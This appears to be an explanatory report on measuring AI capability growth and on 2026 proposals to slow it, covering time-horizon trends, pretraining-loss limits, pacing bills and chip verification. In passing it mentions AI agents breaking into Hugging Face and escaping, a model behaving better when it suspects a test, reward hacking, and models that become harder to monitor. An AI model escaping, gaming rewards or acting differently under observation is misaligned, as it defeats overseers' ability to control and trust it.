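*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is fairly solid, but uncertainty of that size could still hide a 5% effect. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and one possible systematic error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

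The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A change in the doubling time after a new law could reflect which part of the scale models have reached rather than an effect of the law.

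METR's trend also uses public models, so if a law delayed releases but not development, the trend would fall behind progress inside the companies. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed except for one jump, at Mythos, whereas the internal models show a clear acceleration.

Developers have also begun to publish their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist released a chart of his company's loss, and Kaplan then released one of Anthropic's in December 2026. Loss has fallen over time at both companies, but it does not capture what models learn through reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

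Even with perfect measurements, the effect of these rules would be hard to isolate, because the leading model developers mostly face the same laws at the same time, which leaves no good comparison group. The GDPR studies largely avoided this problem by comparing firms that the law affected with similar firms that it did not. Researchers could learn more from company records that show when each model finished training, when it passed its tests, and what still had to happen before its release.

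METR's estimate rules out a dramatic slowdown. Better methods and AI's help with research have more than offset any slowing the rules have caused.

### Do compliance costs protect large companies?

Critics argue that compliance costs favor the companies that regulators worry about most, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. For example, 50 compliance staff at $400,000 each would cost a developer $20 million a year, which is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.2% for one with $10 billion.

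The GDPR studies support this concern with quite different data. Demirer and colleagues find that data costs rose less for larger firms, and Frey and colleagues find that the law strengthened established companies in AI patenting. Janßen and colleagues show that new entry can fall sharply. Critics add that a country whose strict rules drive away start-ups and investors loses influence over the technology while growth continues elsewhere.

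The argument that compliance costs deter newcomers is convincing for privacy law and for small companies that build on other developers' models. It is weaker for frontier models, because the cost of compliance staff is unlikely to deter a company that can pay well over $100 million for a training run. SB 53 also uses a revenue test to exempt smaller companies from its most expensive duties. The argument is stronger for the EU's systemic-risk duties, which have no such exemption and apply above a compute threshold that a well-funded start-up can afford to pass.

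### Do disclosure duties prepare the way for limits?

Supporters of disclosure duties value them mainly for what they allow governments to do later, so they can accept that the duties have hardly slowed growth. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence governments lack. It also gives California a reason to hire people who understand the subject. Michael Chen, who worked on the report with Ziosi, has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

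A government that wants to limit capability growth will need staff who can tell whether a developer has crossed the limit, and a legal right to the relevant data. METR had no such right when it worked at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, but removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the published version, explaining that the evidence could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a law that forced companies to publish their methods might also speed up capability growth. A regulator could avoid this by examining the evidence in confidence.

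SB 53 does not give California the power to check what companies say, and the state decided that the law did not even require a report of the attack on Hugging Face. Disclosure will therefore help legislators set limits only if they add a way to verify it. They have little time, because at METR's estimated pace, models' time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years.

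## Proposed laws that would slow capability growth directly

In the second half of 2026, legislators and AI executives began to propose rules that would limit capability growth itself. The proposals would restrict one or more of the following:

- the release of a model to the public
- the training of a new model
- the use of a finished model to build its successor
- capability itself, by forbidding AI above a certain level

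A rule on using AI to build its successors could affect the pace of capability growth most, because AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. Most of the new proposals aim to slow or prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

### Calls from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments mostly lack the means to slow this development.

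In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legally requiring frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators into their offices. The government could block a risky training run. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

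Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the wait on its own initiative. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to work on its successor. In a one-off delay, it also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

### The bills in Congress

The most modest federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. These duties resemble those in state laws already in force and would not limit capability. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan,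 who co-sponsored the original. Her version would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding safety standards, so a regulator would have to decide which models are dangerous.

Two other proposals would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block models, according to Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It also comes closest of the three to controlling the pace of capability growth, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

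An earlier Senate draft included similar powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would have overridden state AI laws and imposed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much stricter. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

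None of these proposals is law. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when the next one begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's SB 27

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* explains that the bill covers developers that spend more than $1 billion. The bill would cap the computing power they use to build more capable systems. Each month, they would also have to publish how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent reviewers could verify the figures.

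Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, writes that it would also require minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before developers can use new models for AI research, and potentially limits on the speed or level of capability. The government would decide how these limits change over time. He writes that the bill could seriously slow progress and that this is its purpose.

The cap would apply to a share of a developer's computing power. Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power for research and the state sets a cap of 40%. Its research computing falls by a third at first. But if the company's total computing power doubles every year, the amount it can use for research returns to the old level after

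12 × log₂(0.6/0.4) ≈ 7 months.

A fixed percentage would therefore slow growth only for a while, so the state would have to keep lowering it for a lasting effect. The state would also need rules for classifying work. An experiment that makes a model more honest may also make it better at research, and a company has reason to call the experiment risk reduction.

California legislators introduced an even stricter measure the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz identifies SB 11 as the moratorium bill.

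### What the proposals would have stopped in 2026

A power to block releases would have let officials examine Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June. Instead, the Commerce Department acted three days after the launch, and customers who had started using the model lost access. But it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible had not been released. Developers could also have kept using blocked models for their own research.

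The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might have noticed the agents escaping, and its liability rule could have made OpenAI pay for the damage. However, most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress had passed it on 1 January 2026, they would not have applied until July 2027.

Amodei's proposed wait would have affected models the public never saw. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November, each stronger than the last. If the August model had qualified as much stronger than its predecessors, a wait of 60 to 90 days would have kept it out of AI research until October or November. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, which would also have had to wait.

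| What the rule restricts | Proposals | Likely effect if it had applied throughout 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act draft | Officials could have delayed Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, but not their use inside the companies |
| Training | Amodei's plan, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Under Amodei's plan, only runs the government judged risky; under the ban, most frontier development |
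| Building a successor | Amodei's plan, SB 27, SB 11 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's researchers would have worked with older models or less computing power |
| Capability | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; possible limits under SB 27 and the SAFE AI Act draft | Depends on where the government set the limit |

A wait slows research more when new models arrive more often. If a developer finishes one every 26 weeks, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of research for about 8% of the time, a 60-day wait for 33% and a 90-day wait for 49%. If it finishes one every two months, a 90-day wait would leave its researchers always working with a model at least one generation old. They would still have a very capable assistant, so progress would slow but not stop.

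The definition of "much stronger" could matter as much as the length of the wait. Anthropic scores its models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its August, September and November models scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. If the law required a wait after every gain of at least five points, it would have delayed the September model but not the November one, which gained only 4.5. A developer could avoid the rule altogether by improving its models in small steps. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

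### Pretraining loss as a speedometer

A limit on capability growth needs a measure of capability that companies cannot easily manipulate. The main candidate so far is pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers average this over a text the model has not seen:

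loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has a loss of

(0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 1.03.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. The perplexity here is about 2.8, which means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

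In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that a model's general abilities come mostly from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He reports OpenAI's figures, which came from text in the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

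The acceleration could partly be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The researcher Toby Ord suspects this, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small, but Mowshowitz, who reports both points in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts this explanation.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting transformative new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

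GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 on OpenAI's test, and an unreleased model scored 0.732 in November. A limit of 0.75 would therefore have allowed the first model and stopped the second. If log-perplexity keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in

(0.732 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years,

or about two and a half months after November. At the pace before 2026, it would have taken nearly a year and a half. Companies that want to agree on a limit before reaching that range have little time.

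Pre-training loss has advantages for this purpose. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, so it gives early warning. It also keeps falling after ordinary benchmarks have become too easy to show progress, and it reflects a wide range of abilities in a single figure.

Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token on the same text. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on a passage, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has an average loss of 1.0, while the one that divides it into 140 has an average loss of 0.71. Regulators could solve this by testing both models on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and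 Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss figures and setting out three objections to loss as a limit. His most convincing objection is that it misses what models learn through reinforcement learning, and he supports it with OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 both report the figures:

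| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's test | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 had about the same loss as GPT-4o but were far more capable, because OpenAI trained them with much more reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most. Pachocki had already acknowledged this gap, and his proposal includes "other measurements", so the table is an argument against relying on loss alone.

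Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the figure. A developer could change the end of pre-training or train for a different objective, making the measured loss worse without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, one Z in the test makes the model's loss infinite, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler changes could be hard to distinguish from ordinary research. By contrast, a company that wanted a low score on a broad capability test would have to make its product worse or lie.

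His third objection is that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high rewards by any means. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, compared with 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

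This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company. Kaplan also acknowledges that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. There is also a risk on the other side, since OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve as well. Neither company has shown which risk is greater.

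Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these are a better basis for a limit than loss alone, but they lack the simplicity that made loss attractive. Because the capability score comes only after training, it can support a rule on using or releasing a model, but a rule on training needs a measure that regulators can check earlier.

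Outsiders would have to verify all these measures. METR had extensive access at Anthropic but still reported significant uncertainty about how to interpret what it saw. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI has made a similar commitment.

### Progress that accumulates under a limit

Even a well-measured limit can fail later. Researchers who are barred from training a stronger model can still discover better methods, and Larsen and colleagues call the build-up of these unused methods an overhang. If the limit ends or one company breaks it, capability could jump close to the level it would have reached without the limit. A thief could also give the unused methods to a developer outside the agreement.

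Different limits cause different overhangs. A cap on research computing leaves chips that a company can quickly return to research, and a wait before release leaves finished models that it can release all at once. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, because the delay gives people time to prepare, and governments may lift the limit gradually or not at all. They would prefer one that also slowed the discovery of new methods. That would require restricting experiments, as SB 27 does by limiting computing power for research.

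### Are the leading companies writing rules for themselves?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that a leading company was using regulation to protect its position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related objection. He agrees that competition among AI companies is dangerous, but says that Anthropic is winning it and should not decide how fast everyone goes.

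A limit's design determines whether it protects the leading company. A capability ceiling shared by all companies hurts the leader most, because its rivals can keep improving until they reach it. A required waiting period for much stronger models also mainly affects whichever company is ahead. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the meaningful restrictions in California's bills apply only to frontier developers and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

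Expensive approval procedures are more likely to protect established companies, which can afford the lawyers and testers. SB 27's 40% cap on the share of computing power used for research would also tend to favor them. A company with many customers could do a lot of research within the cap, whereas a laboratory with no product uses nearly all its computing power for research. The $1 billion threshold would exempt small laboratories but not a well-funded newcomer.

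Karpf's objection is a good reason to prefer laws to voluntary limits. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself but recommended that the law set 60 to 90, and it can change its own rule at any time. Companies that agree among themselves to limit their products may also break antitrust law, and a statute could address that problem.

### China and relocation

Amodei himself gives the main argument against slowing down. In his September essay, he writes that not building AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and a law halves the Americans' speed while the Chinese continue as before. The Chinese developers would gain half a month every month and catch up in a year.

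That calculation assumes that Chinese developers progress independently. If they learn partly from American models, through published research, distillation or theft, slower progress in the United States would slow them too. In that case, protecting weights and methods would preserve more of the lead than moving faster would. Delaying a model's use in research would also set American developers back less than halving their overall pace. But no single country can slow down indefinitely without losing its lead, so a long-lasting limit needs an international agreement.

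Companies might also avoid a limit on research by moving the work to another state or country, since experiments need not involve customers in California. A rule on release is harder to avoid because the developer wants to sell its model where the rule applies. Legislators could make compliance a condition of selling the finished model, wherever the developer did the research. The state would then need access to records held elsewhere, and a court might object to one state controlling work in another. These are reasons to limit research through federal law, even though California is closer to passing a limit.

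### Defining what is forbidden

A ban on superintelligence has to define it before anyone has built it. A definition that requires AI to outperform people at everything may make the ban apply too late, while one that lists warning signs may cover useful systems that already exist. The magazine Reason argues that the list in the Sanders bill would criminalise today's AI.

Self-improvement is hard to define for a similar reason. AI already writes much of the code at leading developers, so a ban on AI helping to build AI would forbid ordinary work. A narrower ban on AI improving itself "without human direction" might forbid almost nothing, because a company can have an employee approve each step without understanding it.

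Limits on how companies use a model would be easier to enforce than limits that depend on a definition of superintelligence. An inspector can check whether a company used a particular model in its research during a 90-day period without deciding whether the model is superintelligent. The law would still have to list which uses count. Writing training code clearly should, as should generating data for the next model, but helping an engineer repair a data centre's cooling system probably should not. The list would need regular updates.

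### What governments have agreed so far

International talks have produced statements of principle but no limit on capability growth. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this.

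Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a suitable forum because it includes both the United States and China. But a government could accept all four principles without slowing any developer, and only independent checks would help enforce a limit.

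### Checking what other countries do with their chips

A country that slows its own developers will want proof that others have done the same. Most proposals for an agreement rely on counting and monitoring AI chips, because large training runs need many chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring the chips in known data centres, and finding hidden ones.

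Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to an approved site. There, they could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check how the owner uses it, and as a last resort they could turn off the power.

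Finding chips that are already hidden is harder. Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. If 100,000 of these each ran at 40% of an H100's top speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

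Some of the technology for detailed checks does not exist yet. Ansari examined 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature, including chips that count their own operations and mathematical proofs of what a company trained. Software can already recognise AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where nobody tried to disguise it. Ansari argues that a treaty only needs chips that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than tamper-proof chips.

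### If capable models need less compute

Slowing capability growth by law becomes harder as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. A treaty that limited only larger runs might then not restrict any developer.

Lowering the limit would solve that problem but create another. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. Using the same chip speed as before, the time a hidden site would need is:

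| Operations needed | 10,000 chips, near the limit of satellite detection | 1,000 chips, well below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10^24 | 3 days | 29 days |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a given capability moves down one row about every 15 months. A site with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to perform 10^26 operations. If it started two and a half years later, it could reach the same capability in a month.

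Koopmanschap and Barten find that searching for hidden chips would fail first, while registering chips at the factory and monitoring known sites would continue to work. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Governments therefore have good reason to start registering chips before agreeing on any limit, because each year without a register adds chips that inspectors may later have to find.

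Chips that measure their own use would arrive much later. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of them are in use, or at least five and a half years in total. If the sixfold trend lasted that long, efficiency would improve by a factor of

6^5.5 ≈ 19,000,

and a single H100 could match a run of 10^26 operations in about five months. The trend may well slow before then. But even at a much lower rate, an agreement that depends on these chips would start when far smaller groups could break it.
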